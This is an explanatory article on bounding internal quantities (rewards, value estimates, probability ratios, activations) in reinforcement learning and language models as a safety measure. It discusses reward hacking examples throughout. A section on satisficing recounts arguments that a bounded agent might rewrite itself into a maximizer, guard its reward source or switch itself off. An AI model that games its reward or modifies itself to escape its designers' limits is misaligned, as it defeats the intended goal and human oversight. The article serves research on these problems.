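# Bounding Internal Quantities as a Safety Measure

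## Internal quantities, bounds and guarantees

A machine learning system computes many numbers that its users never see, such as scores for its own actions, predictions of future scores, probabilities, and the intermediate results of a neural network. Bounding an internal quantity means adding a rule that keeps one of these numbers within a set range. The word "clamp" covers all such rules, including clipping, capping, flooring, and some kinds of regularization. Clamps are appealing as a safety measure partly because they often take only a single line of code, and partly because limiting a number inside the system might also limit the system's behavior.

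Inferring a limit on a system's behavior from a limit on an internal quantity sometimes works but often fails. A behavioral guarantee is a proven limit on what a system does or how often it does it. A limit on an internal quantity provides such a guarantee only if something connects that quantity to the behavior.

### The reinforcement learning loop

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) uses the example of a drone that serves as a flying base station for phone users. At each step, the drone's controller reads the current situation (positions, battery level, demand) and picks an action, such as moving in some direction. The environment then returns a new situation and a reward, a single number that scores what just happened, and the cycle repeats. The controller's rule for picking actions is called its policy, and it usually gives a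 probability for each available action.

Training aims at the return, which is the sum of all future rewards with later ones counting for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how fast future rewards lose weight. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to a return of 10; with γ = 0.99, it adds up to 100. If no reward is larger than 1 in size, the return cannot exceed 1/(1 − γ), so a bound on the reward implies a bound on the return. Rewards can be high for a while and the return still poor, as when a drone hovers over a crowd until its battery dies.

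Because the return lies in the future, the system learns to predict it, and that prediction is the value estimate. Suppose the estimate for the current situation is 5, the next step brings a reward of 1, the estimate for the new situation is 6, and γ is 0.9. The revised estimate of the return is 1 + 0.9 × 6 = 6.4, which is 1.4 more than the system predicted. The update uses this difference to raise the value estimate for the old situation and to make the action just taken more probable. Hessel, van Hasselt and colleagues (2019), in *On Inductive Biases in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, point out that in many algorithms the size of the updates grows in proportion to the returns. Settings that suit a game with small scores may therefore fail on a game with large ones.

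Designers usually train on a measurable score, the proxy reward, in place of the outcome they want, such as winning a race or helping a customer. Reward hacking means raising the proxy reward while the intended outcome gets worse. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) retells the standard example, which comes from the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The game gives points for hitting targets along the course, and researchers used those points as the reward. The trained boat found a lagoon where it could circle forever, knocking over three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and never finished the race, but it scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

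Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) formally defined reward hacking in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. A proxy is hackable if switching from one policy to another can raise the expected proxy return while lowering the expected true return. They proved that if training can reach any policy, including those that choose actions at random, every proxy is hackable unless it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does or one of the two rewards is constant. This is a reason to limit which policies training can reach, which several clamps try to do.

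### One pass through a language model

A language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a family of these models. The larger model has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens and 61 layers, and it represents each token as a vector of 7,168 numbers.

The model splits the text into tokens and looks up a starting vector for each. Every layer then revises these vectors, using information from earlier tokens. The numbers a network computes along the way are its activations. Each of this model's 61 layers outputs 7,168 numbers per token, which makes more than 430,000 activations per token, not counting those inside the layers. From the last token's final vector, the model computes a score for each entry in the vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities. The software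 then uses these probabilities to draw a token, appends it to the text and starts the next pass.

This also makes a language model a policy, with the text so far as the situation and the next token as the action. In *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) write the probability of a whole answer as the product of its tokens' probabilities, each given the text before it. In their setting, the finished answer receives a single reward between 0 and 1.

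Designers can put a clamp at several points in the two processes. The reference policy in the table is the earlier or trusted policy used as the standard of comparison.

| Quantity | Where it arises | Typical clamp |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | After each action, or at the end of an answer | Clip to a range such as −1 to 1 |
| Value estimate | When the system predicts its return | A cap on the prediction |
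| Probability ratio: how many times more likely an output is under the trained policy than under the reference policy | During the update | Clip to a range such as 0.8 to 1.2 |
| KL divergence: an average measure of how much one probability distribution departs from another | When training compares the two policies | A penalty on the divergence |
| Entropy: a measure of how spread out the policy's choices are | In the probabilities over actions or tokens | A floor |
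| Activation | In every layer, on every pass | Clip each number, or cap the vector along one direction |

### Clips, floors, penalties and constraints

A hard clip replaces a value outside the allowed range by the nearest value inside it. The textbook formula, as in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025), is

clip(x, a, b) = min(max(x, a), b).

Suppose a reward of 7 is clipped to the range from −1 to 1. The larger of 7 and −1 is 7, and the smaller of 7 and 1 is 1, so the learner receives 1. A reward of 0.4 passes unchanged. A reward of 700 also becomes 1, so after clipping it is indistinguishable from the reward of 7. A cap applies only the upper bound, min(x, b), and a floor applies only the lower bound, max(x, a).

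A penalty changes the training objective but sets no fixed limit on the quantity. The system maximizes its return minus a coefficient times the unwanted quantity. With a constraint, the problem is to find the policy with the highest return among those that keep the quantity at or below a stated level.

Bista warns that a drone with a penalty of 100 for a collision may still choose to collide if it expects more reward elsewhere. Suppose a cautious route earns 40 and a reckless one earns 150 with one collision. After the penalty, the reckless route is worth 50, so the drone would choose it. A penalty of 120 would reverse the choice, until another route with one collision offered 170. A constraint of no collisions would rule out the reckless route, whatever it earned. Penalties are also averaged across flights, so with a penalty of 100, a policy that crashes on one flight in a hundred loses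 only one point per flight on average, which a slightly faster route can make up.

Some penalties, however, do enforce the limit exactly. *Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025) includes a proof that in convex problems, a penalty on the excess over the limit gives exactly the constrained solution once its coefficient passes a certain threshold. Convex problems are roughly those in which any mixture of two acceptable solutions is also acceptable and no worse than the mixture of their scores. Smooth penalties, by contrast, such as the square of the excess, typically match the constrained problem only as the coefficient goes to infinity, according to *CSPO* (2026).

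Deep learning problems are rarely convex, and the threshold is rarely known. In *Position*, Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) give a small example in which no coefficient works when the penalty is a fixed weight on the quantity itself. The task is to minimize cos(x), for x between 0 and π/2, while keeping sin(x) at or below a limit, say 0.5. The solution is x = π/6, where sin(x) is exactly 0.5. If a penalty replaces the limit, the task becomes minimizing cos(x) + c·sin(x). For every c below 1, the minimum is at x = π/2, where sin(x) is 1, twice the limit. For every c above 1, the minimum is at x = 0, which respects the limit but gives the worst possible cos(x), so no choice of c gives π/6. Ramirez and colleagues accept penalties for soft preferences but object to them for requirements that nobody meant to trade away.

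A training method can still violate a constraint it is given. The common Lagrangian method adds a penalty and adjusts its coefficient during training, raising it when the quantity exceeds the limit and lowering it when the quantity is below the limit. *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control* (2019) notes that in practice this method often violates the limit during training, because the current coefficient may still favor an unsafe policy. *Should Service Requirements Be Scalarized or Constrained When Minimizing Costs?* (2026), a case study on heating and cooling control, compares a fixed penalty, a Lagrangian coefficient and a projection. The Lagrangian coefficient limits only the average violation, not the violation at each step. The projection replaces each proposed action, before it takes effect, with the nearest action that a model predicts will meet the requirement.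 This extends hard clipping from numbers to actions, but its reliability depends on the accuracy of the model's predictions.

### Range, stability and behavior

People make three claims about clamps, and evidence for one is easily mistaken for evidence for another. The most modest is that the clamped number stays in range. The second is that training becomes more stable, without sudden jumps in the loss (the error that training is supposed to reduce). The third is that the clamp limits what the system does.

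*DeepSeek-V4* supports the first two. Its developers traced jumps in the loss to extreme activations, so they clipped one component inside the layers to the range from −10 to 10 and capped another at 10. This removed the outliers and helped stabilize training, though they left the full theoretical explanation open. They did not present the clamp as a limit on what the model writes. Clipping does not always keep training stable. *PowLU* (2026), which proposes an alternative to the usual layer function, describes a model of 124 billion parameters in which clipping activations only delayed the jump in the loss until around step 77,000.

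Many clamps were introduced for stability and only later came to be seen as safety measures. Designers of game-playing systems clipped rewards to the range from −1 to 1 to make update sizes comparable across games, as Hessel and colleagues explain. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) then listed a cap on reward among the possible defenses against reward hacking. Activation clamps have a similar history. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) keeps activations along one direction above a minimum to hold a chatbot to its usual persona, and *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) uses the same kind of clamp to reduce reward hacking. The arithmetic is close to DeepSeek's, but the claim is about behavior, so only behavioral tests can support it.

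### Three questions for any clamp

A clip on an activation holds by construction, because the network passes on only the clipped number. The best-known clip in reinforcement learning, used in proximal policy optimization (PPO), does not guarantee its bound. PPO clips the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one, typically to a range such as 0.8 to 1.2, but only inside the training objective. When raising an action's probability would improve the objective, that example stops pushing the ratio up once it passes 1.2. Other examples still change the same network parameters and can carry the ratio further. Wang, He and colleagues (2019), in *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization*, measured ratios above 4 on almost all their tasks, against a nominal limit of 1.2. Across a million samples, the condition under which an update pushes an out-of-range ratio further out occurred 25 to 45 percent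 of the time, depending on the task. The clip also covers only sampled actions, and *Entropy Ratio Clipping as a Soft Global Constraint for Stable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that the probabilities of all the others may drift.

A theorem or a measurement can link an internal quantity to behavior. A theorem can be true but give a bound too loose to be informative. For example, some reinforcement learning methods rely on an estimate of how much an update will improve the policy. A classical result limits the error of that estimate to T(T − 1)δ, where T is the number of tokens in an answer and δ is the largest divergence at any one token between the two policies being compared. Li and colleagues calculate that for 4,096 tokens and a divergence of 0.0001, this limit is 1,677, although the reward cannot exceed 1. Their tighter theorems reduce the limit to 8.2, or to 4.1 with further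 information about the divergence, both still above the maximum reward. A measurement can be more informative than a loose theorem, but it only supports conclusions about conditions like those tested.

A bound can fail if the same behavior can arise by another path or build up over many steps. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* notes that a cap on reward can rule out extreme strategies with a small chance of an enormous payoff. But it cannot stop a cleaning robot from closing its eyes to avoid seeing dirt, because the robot collects only the ordinary reward for a clean room. The paper also notes that designers may need to cap the total reward, because a cap on each step still lets the total grow. The CoastRunners boat never received an unusual reward for any one target, so a per-step cap above the value of a single target would have changed nothing.

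Small permitted changes multiply in language models too. If the probability of each token can rise by a factor of up to 1.2, a 50-token reply can become 1.2⁵⁰, or about 9,100, times more likely. *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that a shift at an early token contributes more to the error than the same shift near the end, because it affects all the text that follows.

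## Clipping and squashing rewards

The best-known limit on reward dates from 2015, when Mnih and colleagues at Google DeepMind clipped game rewards to the range from −1 to 1. They had built the deep Q-network (DQN), a program that learned to play dozens of Atari video games using the same settings for all of them. Scores differ greatly between these games. A point in Pong is worth 1 and a ghost in Ms. Pac-Man can be worth 1,600, but after clipping each counted as 1.

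*Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues, 2016) shows that updates to most of the network grow faster than the returns. The last layer's weights must scale with the values it predicts. Updates to earlier layers scale with both those weights and the prediction error, which also grows with the values, so doubling the returns quadruples the updates. In the paper's tests with a later version of DQN, the typical update size without clipping varied between games by a factor of more than a million, so no single learning rate (the setting that scales every update) could suit them all. Clipping reduced that factor to almost ten thousand.

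### How clipping changes the goal

Suppose one route through a game brings a single reward of 100 and another brings two rewards of 1. After clipping, the first route is worth 1 and the second is still worth 2, or slightly less with discounting, so the learner prefers the worse route. In most Atari games, every nonzero reward has a magnitude of at least 1, so a learner with clipped rewards maximizes how often it scores, regardless of how many points it gets each time.

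Clipping affects negative rewards in the same way. A penalty of −100 for an accident becomes −1, which two ordinary rewards more than offset, so the penalty no longer rules out accidents as the designer intended.

Clipping from below does less harm when the extreme values come from how the reward is computed. *LongR* (2026), a method for training language models to reason over long documents, uses a reward based on a ratio that never exceeds 1 but has no lower limit. Clipping it at −1 raised one model's score on LongBench v2, a test of long-document reasoning, from 36.23 to 36.98 percent.

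Van Hasselt and colleagues saw clipping change the agent's goal in Ms. Pac-Man. The agent trained on clipped rewards did not favor ghosts over pellets, although ghosts are worth far more. An agent trained on the true rewards learned to hunt ghosts and scored higher. In Time Pilot, clipping happened to help, even though it removed information about the game. The agent with true rewards rushed to shoot a mothership, which brings many points and opens the next level. The clipped agent ignored the mothership, shot at anything that moved, and scored more in the long run. Van Hasselt and colleagues attributed this partly to short-sightedness, since with γ = 0.99 both agents optimized only about the next dozen seconds.

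### PopArt

PopArt, the method that van Hasselt and colleagues proposed in place of clipping, made it possible for the agents to learn from true rewards. It keeps a running mean μ and standard deviation σ of the returns that the network is learning to predict, and trains the network on the normalized value (return − μ)/σ. Whenever μ and σ change, it also adjusts the last layer so that the predictions, converted back to the original scale, stay the same. For example, suppose the network outputs 5 when μ is 0 and σ is 1, and new data then change μ to 3 and σ to 2. PopArt adjusts the last layer so that it outputs (5 − 3)/2 = 1, which converts back to 2 × 1 + 3 = 5.

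PopArt also bounds an internal quantity. If β is the weight that the running averages give to the newest return, the normalized value always lies between −√((1 − β)/β) and √((1 − β)/β), regardless of the game's rewards. For β = 0.0001, the range is about −100 to 100. Unlike clipping, the formula is linear for any given μ and σ, so the larger of two returns stays larger, and a difference of 98 is still 98 times as large as a difference of 1.

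PopArt did at least as well as clipping on 32 of 57 games. The median difference in score was only 0.4 percent in its favor, and the mean difference was 34 percent. In *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt*, Hessel, Soyer and colleagues (2018) then took on the harder problem of training one network to play all 57 games at once. They added PopArt to IMPALA, a system that trains one network on experience from many copies of the games. The table gives the median score over the games, where 0 percent is random play and 100 percent is a human player's score.

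| Agent | Trained on clipped rewards | Trained on true rewards |
|---|---|---|
| IMPALA | 59.7% | 0.3% |
| PopArt-IMPALA | 110.7% | 107.0% |

Without clipping, plain IMPALA learned nothing on at least half the games. With PopArt, clipping changed the score by less than four points. So most of the benefit of clipping came from controlling the scale of the updates, which PopArt can do without changing the goal. PopArt also nearly doubled the score when rewards were clipped. Hessel and colleagues explain that clipping each reward does not equalize the returns, which still depend on how often rewards arrive and how well the agent plays.

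### Preference As Reward

Designers bound rewards in language model training for a different reason, which is that very high rewards are often the least trustworthy. The reward usually comes from a reward model, a network trained on people's choices between pairs of answers, and its score is only an estimate of how much people will like an answer.

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), using Gemma2-2B, a small Google language model. They first trained the model to imitate good answers, then used PPO to train it against a reward model that picked the preferred answer about 70 percent of the time. They used a larger model, DeepSeek-V3, to judge how often the new answers beat those of the starting model. With plain PPO, this win rate collapsed once the reward passed about 6. The trained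 model offered to "fuse captivating cosmic threads" when a user asked for slides on chip design in aerospace and defense.

The simplest remedy they tried was a ceiling, min(r, 5.0). Lowering the ceiling reduced hacking, as did a stronger penalty on KL divergence from the starting model. They went on to propose a smooth bound, Preference As Reward (PAR):

r_PAR = σ(r − r_ref), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

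Here σ no longer means the standard deviation. It is the sigmoid function, which squashes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The reference reward r_ref is the reward model's score for an answer the starting model gave to the same prompt. The default version averages the formula over ten such answers, though using one worked about as well. Reward models of this kind learn to predict people's choices with the same sigmoid, so the result can be read as the predicted probability that a person would prefer the new answer to the reference.

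An answer that scores the same as the reference gets a reward of 0.5. Scoring 2 points higher adds 0.38, the next 2 points add 0.10, and the 2 after that add less than 0.02, which brings the reward to 0.998. Training therefore pushes scores up strongly at the start, when higher scores usually do mean better answers, and weakly later on.

Fu and colleagues support the method with a theorem about variance. If every reward is below 1 in size and γ is below 1, the variance of the return is at most 1/(1 − γ)². The proof takes two steps. The return must lie between −1/(1 − γ) and 1/(1 − γ), and the variance of any quantity confined to a range is at most a quarter of the range's width squared. For γ = 0.99 the bound is 10,000. Their own experiments used γ = 1, where the formula gives no bound at all. A simple argument fills the gap, because the squashed reward arrives once, at the end of an answer,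 and a number between 0 and 1 cannot have a variance above 1/4. (The KL penalty adds a further term to the return.)

A second theorem justifies the sigmoid in particular. Training could reward each answer with a random 1 or 0, according to whether a simulated person preferred it. Rewarding it with the probability of being preferred, which is the sigmoid's output, gives the same average update with the least possible variance. Both theorems concern noise in training, and they would hold even if the reward model scored bad answers above good ones.

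### What the experiments found

Fu and colleagues compared PAR with other ways of treating the reward. The table gives win rates against the starting model on AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of test prompts, adjusted for answer length. The last column uses the best version of each model saved during training.

| Treatment of the reward | After one pass through the data | Best saved version |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 70.5% |
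| Clip to within one standard deviation of the running mean | 0.0% | 70.6% |
| Subtract the running mean, divide by the standard deviation | 0.0% | 69.9% |
| Logarithm of a sigmoid | 47.6% | 72.2% |
| Rescale by the running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 69.0% |
| PAR | 70.8% | 69.4% |

(They picked the best version on different prompts, which is why PAR's can score below its final one.)

Clipping around the running mean failed completely, probably because the allowed range moves with the rewards. With a standard deviation of 1, the range is 1 to 3 when the mean is 2, and 7 to 9 once training has raised the mean to 8. The clip removes outliers among the current rewards but doesn't limit how high rewards can rise during training. Changing the reward model gave mixed results. Penalizing large scores while training the reward model, a soft form of clipping, also ended at 0 percent, but averaging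 the weights of five reward models reached 60.7 percent.

The differences nearly vanish in the last column, where plain PPO, stopped at the right moment, did as well as PAR. PAR's advantage is a longer period in which to stop training. It kept its high win rate over two passes through the data, while min-max rescaling and averaging reward models did not. Fu and colleagues concede that PAR does not improve peak performance and that hacking is unavoidable if training goes on long enough.

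The training method can also undo the squashing. GRPO, a common alternative to PPO, samples several answers to a prompt, subtracts their mean reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. Take three answers that lead the reference by 4, 5 and 6 points. PAR maps their rewards to between 0.982 and 0.998, but GRPO then rescales them to −1.36, 0.36 and 1.00. Without PAR they would be −1.22, 0 and 1.22, so the incentive to move from a lead of 4 to a lead of 6 is almost as strong with PAR as without it. Fu and colleagues saw no reward hacking under GRPO with or without PAR, and PAR helped slightly late in training. Their runs therefore do not show whether this matters in practice.

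### Stopping at a threshold

If a reward is informative only up to some level, training could aim for that level and stop. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) tried this in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, training GPT-2, an early language model, to continue everyday conversations. They used two rewards, one for matching the wording of a human reply and one for matching its intent, such as asking a question. In place of human ratings, they used an average of other measures of text quality. As training raised either reward, this average rose and then fell, and they call the turning point the proxy point.

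They then compared several ways of using the proxy points as limits. The best result came from keeping the model as close as possible to its original policy while holding each reward at its proxy point. Requiring each reward to reach at least its proxy point did slightly worse, perhaps because the intent reward kept rising past it. Maximizing both rewards subject to upper limits did worse than either, although both rewards stayed below their limits throughout. Moskovitz and colleagues suspect that conflict between the objective and the limits made training unstable.

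The level has to be accurate, since targets 10 percent too high or too low gave worse results. Targets chosen for the two rewards together worked better than targets chosen separately, because raising one reward affected the other. Finding the levels requires some access to the true objective, which the reward model was supposed to replace. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) uses the method as a baseline with a learned reward model. It handles the uncertainty by repeating the search and taking the lowest proxy point found. A survey, *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), describes a related proof that true performance rises to a single peak and then declines when a method optimizes a proxy while the model is answering. An algorithm can estimate where the decline starts.

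Moskovitz and colleagues also limit the average reward, but not the reward for each answer. If half the answers score 0 and half score 10, the average is 5, so it can meet its target even when some answers are hacked. Fu and colleagues cap the reward for each answer separately.

### The cost of a ceiling

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) explain in *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* that capping rewards limits hacking but gives excellent and merely acceptable answers the same score. They measured the effect in a setting where the language model stays fixed and a learned estimate of the final reward adjusts its token probabilities as it writes. With Qwen3-8B, steering by the unmodified reward raised the average reward from 2.95 to 3.10, while steering by a capped reward raised it only to 2.96. With a different steering method, the capped reward did slightly better than the unmodified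 one, at 3.29 against 3.26.

They use the range differently. Their theorem covers rewards between 0 and a maximum B, for a model that a KL penalty keeps near its original policy. The best reward in this range gives B to every answer whose true reward is above a threshold and 0 to every answer below it. For each prompt, the threshold is the average true reward that the resulting policy earns.

In the paper's example, a model answers a political question with a slant 90 percent of the time and neutrally 10 percent, and the user values the slanted answer at 1 and the neutral one at 2. With those values as rewards and a penalty coefficient of 1, the neutral answer's share rises only to 23 percent. With rewards of 0 and 3, it rises to 69 percent. In the experiments, a smoothed version of the threshold reached an average reward of 3.37 with the first steering method and 3.40 with the second.

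The theorem assumes that the reward being reshaped accurately measures what the user wants. If it comes from a flawed reward model, an answer that exploits the flaws and scores above the threshold receives the full B. The averages above have a related weakness because the same reward model both guided and scored the answers. As a check, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 compare answers. It rated the threshold method's answers at least as good as those produced with the unmodified reward about two-thirds of the time. They did not report the same check for the plain cap.

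### Why the top answer stays on top

The sigmoid is strictly increasing, so if answer A scores higher than answer B before squashing, it still does afterward. The answer with the highest score still ranks first, whatever the reason for its score. Suppose a reward model gives 2 to a plain answer, 5 to a good one and 9 to one that exploits a flaw, and the reference reward is 2.

| Answer | Raw reward | Ceiling of 5 | PAR |
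|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 2 | 2 | 0.500 |
| Good | 5 | 5 | 0.953 |
| Hacked | 9 | 5 | 0.999 |

PAR shrinks the hacked answer's advantage over the good one from 4 points to less than 0.05, but a system that maximizes only the PAR reward will still end at the hacked answer. This fits Fu and colleagues' observation that PAR delayed hacking without raising the peak. If the reward model had given the hacked answer a 4, below the good one, squashing would not have been needed to keep the system from choosing it.

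A ceiling instead gives the hacked answer and the good answer the same reward. Which one the model learns to give then depends on other factors, such as which it already tends to give or which is easier to learn. The ceiling also has to be set at the right value. In this example, a ceiling of 10 would change nothing, and a ceiling of 2 would give the plain answer the same reward too.

*CoRe* (2026) reports a tie of this kind in a language model that rewrites search queries for a video platform. The system cut each rewritten query off at a fixed number of tokens before scoring it, so a query that ran past the limit earned the same reward as one that stopped there. The model drifted toward overlong queries, and the reward did not reveal this. Within the limit, the model also learned to mention several possible meanings at once, because the scoring model gave higher scores to broad keyword coverage.

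A cap gives the same reward to every output that reaches or exceeds it, which is harmless when a model can exceed the cap only by reward hacking. Some systems reward each step of a chain of reasoning, so a model can collect more reward by repeating itself or adding steps. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes two remedies, capping the reward for each step and limiting how much the reward can change between neighboring steps. With a cap on single steps, a model can still gain reward by padding its reasoning unless extra steps earn nothing. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* warns more generally that every term a designer adds to a reward gives the policy something new to exploit.

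Squashing can change the ranking of choices whose outcomes are uncertain. Suppose one strategy always scores 3, and another scores 9 half the time and 0 otherwise. The gamble has the higher average score, 4.5. With PAR and a reference of 2, however, the safe strategy has an average reward of 0.73 and the gamble 0.56. Bounding a reward thus makes gambling on a very high score less attractive, which is the benefit *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* gives for capping rewards.

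### Bounded utility and satisficing

An older debate concerns what would happen if a highly capable agent had a bounded goal. According to the etymology site World Wide Words, the economist Herbert Simon introduced the word "satisfice," a blend of "satisfy" and "suffice," in 1956. A satisficer looks for an option that is good enough, while a maximizer looks for the best. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) gives a modern version of the task, in which an agent facing several slot machines must find one whose average payout exceeds a set level.

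In *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011), Stuart Armstrong considers an agent that makes paperclips. Its expected utility is the average of how much it values each possible outcome, weighted by probability. If utility equals the number of paperclips, a maximizer always wants more. Suppose instead that utility stops rising at ten paperclips. An agent that is 90 percent sure it has made ten, and would otherwise have none, has an expected utility of 9. Counting them again might raise its confidence to 99 percent and its expected utility to 9.9. A third count might raise its expected utility to 9.99. Armstrong says such an agent would "obsessively count" its paperclips. The bound limits how much utility the agent can gain, but not how much effort it puts into gaining the last fraction. An agent with a bounded reward would likewise have a reason to guard whatever delivers that reward.

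A penalty on effort would change this. If each count reduced utility by 0.05, the agent would still gain from the count that raises expected utility from 9.9 to 9.99, but not from the next, which could add at most 0.01. However, the penalty must cover every way of gaining certainty, or the agent will use the ones that aren't penalized.

Armstrong's satisficer is meant to avoid the counting. It aims for an expected utility of 9 and seeks no more once it gets there. Armstrong objects that it may turn itself into a maximizer. A maximizer of the same utility achieves at least as much expected utility as a satisficer, so if any plan reaches the target, becoming a maximizer and letting it do the planning will too. For an agent that can rewrite itself, this may be the easiest plan available. He concludes that satisficers may be as dangerous as maximizers unless their designers manage to forbid every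 version of this move.

In replies to Armstrong, several commenters disputed the step from "may" to "will." One argued that a satisficer that has already reached its target has no reason to change. Armstrong answered that the agent might miss the target if it remained a satisficer, but would reach it if it became a maximizer. Another commenter gave an example. Sally wants an expected 9 paperclips and enters a game show. If she loses a coin toss, she gets 8. If she wins, the host offers her 9, then 10 if she declines. As a satisficer she would accept the 9, so before the toss she can expect only 8.5. As a maximizer she would hold out for 10, so she can expect 9. She therefore has to rewrite herself to reach her target. A different commenter replied that an agent able to commit to a whole strategy in advance could plan to decline the 9 without rewriting itself.

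Another objection concerns where the limit is applied. Armstrong's agent caps the average, min(E[paperclips], 9), where E is the expected value. It would accept a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of making 10¹⁰¹ paperclips, because the average is 10. An agent that caps each outcome before averaging, E[min(paperclips, 9)], would value that gamble at almost nothing and prefer 9 paperclips for certain. It would gain almost nothing from a maximizer that takes such gambles. Moskovitz and colleagues likewise set targets for the average rather than a ceiling on each answer. Capping each outcome removes the incentive to take long shots, but it again gives the agent a reason to keep counting its paperclips to make sure it has 9.

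One commenter proposed a two-sided target, with a utility of 1 if the expected number of paperclips is between 8 and 11 and 0 otherwise. An unlimited maximizer would overshoot that range, so the agent has a reason not to become one. Armstrong replied that this agent is still a maximizer, only with a bounded utility, and the two agreed that the rest of their dispute was about terminology. The GPT-2 experiment is a small parallel, since holding rewards at their targets worked slightly better than letting them go higher.

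Armstrong also considered requiring that expected utility never fall below the target later. The agent could meet that requirement by blinding itself or switching itself off, like the cleaning robot that closes its eyes, because it would then receive no bad news that could lower its estimate. Other commenters thought a satisficer might make only modest demands, because seizing control would provoke opposition, or might build an unrestrained maximizer as a tool and leave it running. Armstrong's definition does not settle which of these it would do because, like a ceiling on reward, it ranks all options above the target equally.

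## Capping value estimates

Clipping every reward also limits the return a system can earn, but it doesn't limit the system's prediction of that return. In one large set of Atari experiments, no true value could exceed 100, yet estimates often passed a million. The most direct remedy is to cap the estimates.

### How estimates become too high

Many systems, including DQN, learn a value for each action, written Q(s, a). It predicts the return from taking action a in situation s and choosing well afterward. After each step, the system moves Q(s, a) toward a target,

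y = r + γ · max Q(s′, a′),

where r is the reward, s′ is the new situation and the maximum covers the actions available there. This method is called Q-learning. Most of the target is itself an estimate, and researchers call the practice of training one estimate on another bootstrapping.

Taking the maximum favors estimates that are too high. Suppose two actions are both worth 10, and each estimate is independently off by +2 or −2 with equal chance. The errors average zero, but the larger estimate is 12 three times out of four and 8 otherwise, so it averages 11. The target includes the extra 1, which makes the estimate for the previous situation too high as well. If every maximum adds 1, the overestimate e stops growing only when e = γ(e + 1). For γ = 0.99, that gives e = 99.

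Estimates can also grow because they share parameters. *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* (van Hasselt et al., 2018) illustrates this with a classic example of two situations, the first of which leads to the second. All rewards are 0, so both true values are 0. A single weight w sets both estimates, w for the first situation and 2w for the second. If training updates only the first estimate, it moves w toward γ · 2w, where γ is the discount factor. With w = 1 and γ = 0.99, the target is 1.98, so w rises. This raises the second estimate and therefore the next target, so w keeps growing without limit.

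The "deadly triad" of the title makes this possible. It combines bootstrapping, estimates that share parameters, and training on situations in different proportions from those the policy would meet. DQN has all three. To see how often the combination goes wrong, van Hasselt and colleagues trained 336 configurations of DQN on 57 Atari games, three times each. They clipped rewards to the range from −1 to 1 and used γ = 0.99, so any estimate above 100 or below −100 had to be wrong.

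With plain Q-learning, 61 percent of runs produced impossible value estimates. The share was 94 percent when the target used one real reward before relying on an estimate, and 21 percent when it used ten. Computing the target from an older copy of the network, called a target network, made impossible values much rarer. Double Q-learning, in which one network picks the best next action and another supplies its value, also made them much rarer. Estimates that passed a million usually fell back below 100, and none grew without limit.

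Runs with impossible estimates tended to play worse, but some played reasonably well with estimates around 1,000, apparently because the better actions still had the higher estimates. The largest networks produced the most impossible values under plain Q-learning, and also some of the best scores.

### The natural limits

Since a reward of 1 at every step has a discounted sum of 1/(1 − γ), rewards between R_min and R_max give a return between R_min/(1 − γ) and R_max/(1 − γ). For rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, the range is 0 to 100. An estimate of 130 must be wrong, and replacing it with 100 brings it closer to the true value. Kolomeytsev (2026), in *A Convergence Framework for Deep V-Learning*, proves in general that clipping never moves an estimate farther from any value inside the range.

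Designers usually apply the clip to the next situation's value when they compute the target:

y = r + γ · clip(max Q(s′, a′), R_min/(1 − γ), R_max/(1 − γ)).

The whole target then also stays in range. At the upper end, for example, the target is 1 + 0.99 × 100 = 100. The network's output has no such limit, so it can still go slightly out of range.

In the two-situation example, clipping the target stops the growth, but at the wrong value. With limits of −100 and 100, w rises until the second estimate reaches the cap. From then on the target for the first situation is 0.99 × 100 = 99, and w settles there, although the true value is 0.

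In *Efficient Sparse-Reward Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with a High Replay Ratio and Regularization*, Hiraoka (2023) tested target clipping on 12 simulated robotics tasks, such as pushing a block or turning an egg to a given position. The reward was 0 when the object was at its goal and −1 otherwise, so the clipping limits were −1/(1 − γ) and 0. The learner averaged over many value networks and updated them many times per step. This method had worked well on other tasks, but it did poorly on these until Hiraoka added hindsight experience replay, which relabels a failed attempt as a success at reaching wherever the object ended up.

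Hindsight replay improved the results but pushed the estimates far outside the possible range. Clipping the targets brought the estimates almost entirely back into range and improved performance further, mainly on the robot arm tasks, where the estimates had been furthest out of range. The combined method needed about half as many samples as the best earlier methods. On the hardest tasks, such as moving an egg to a full target position and orientation, success stayed close to zero with or without clipping.

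### A proof that truncation stops divergence

Chen, Clarke and Maguluri (2022) proved in *Target Network and Truncation Overcome the Deadly Triad in Q-Learning* that a target network and truncation together are enough to keep one form of Q-learning stable. Truncation means clipping the value estimates for the next situation to between −1/(1 − γ) and 1/(1 − γ). The target network stays fixed while the system fits new estimates to its targets. The system then copies the new estimates into the target network and repeats the process.

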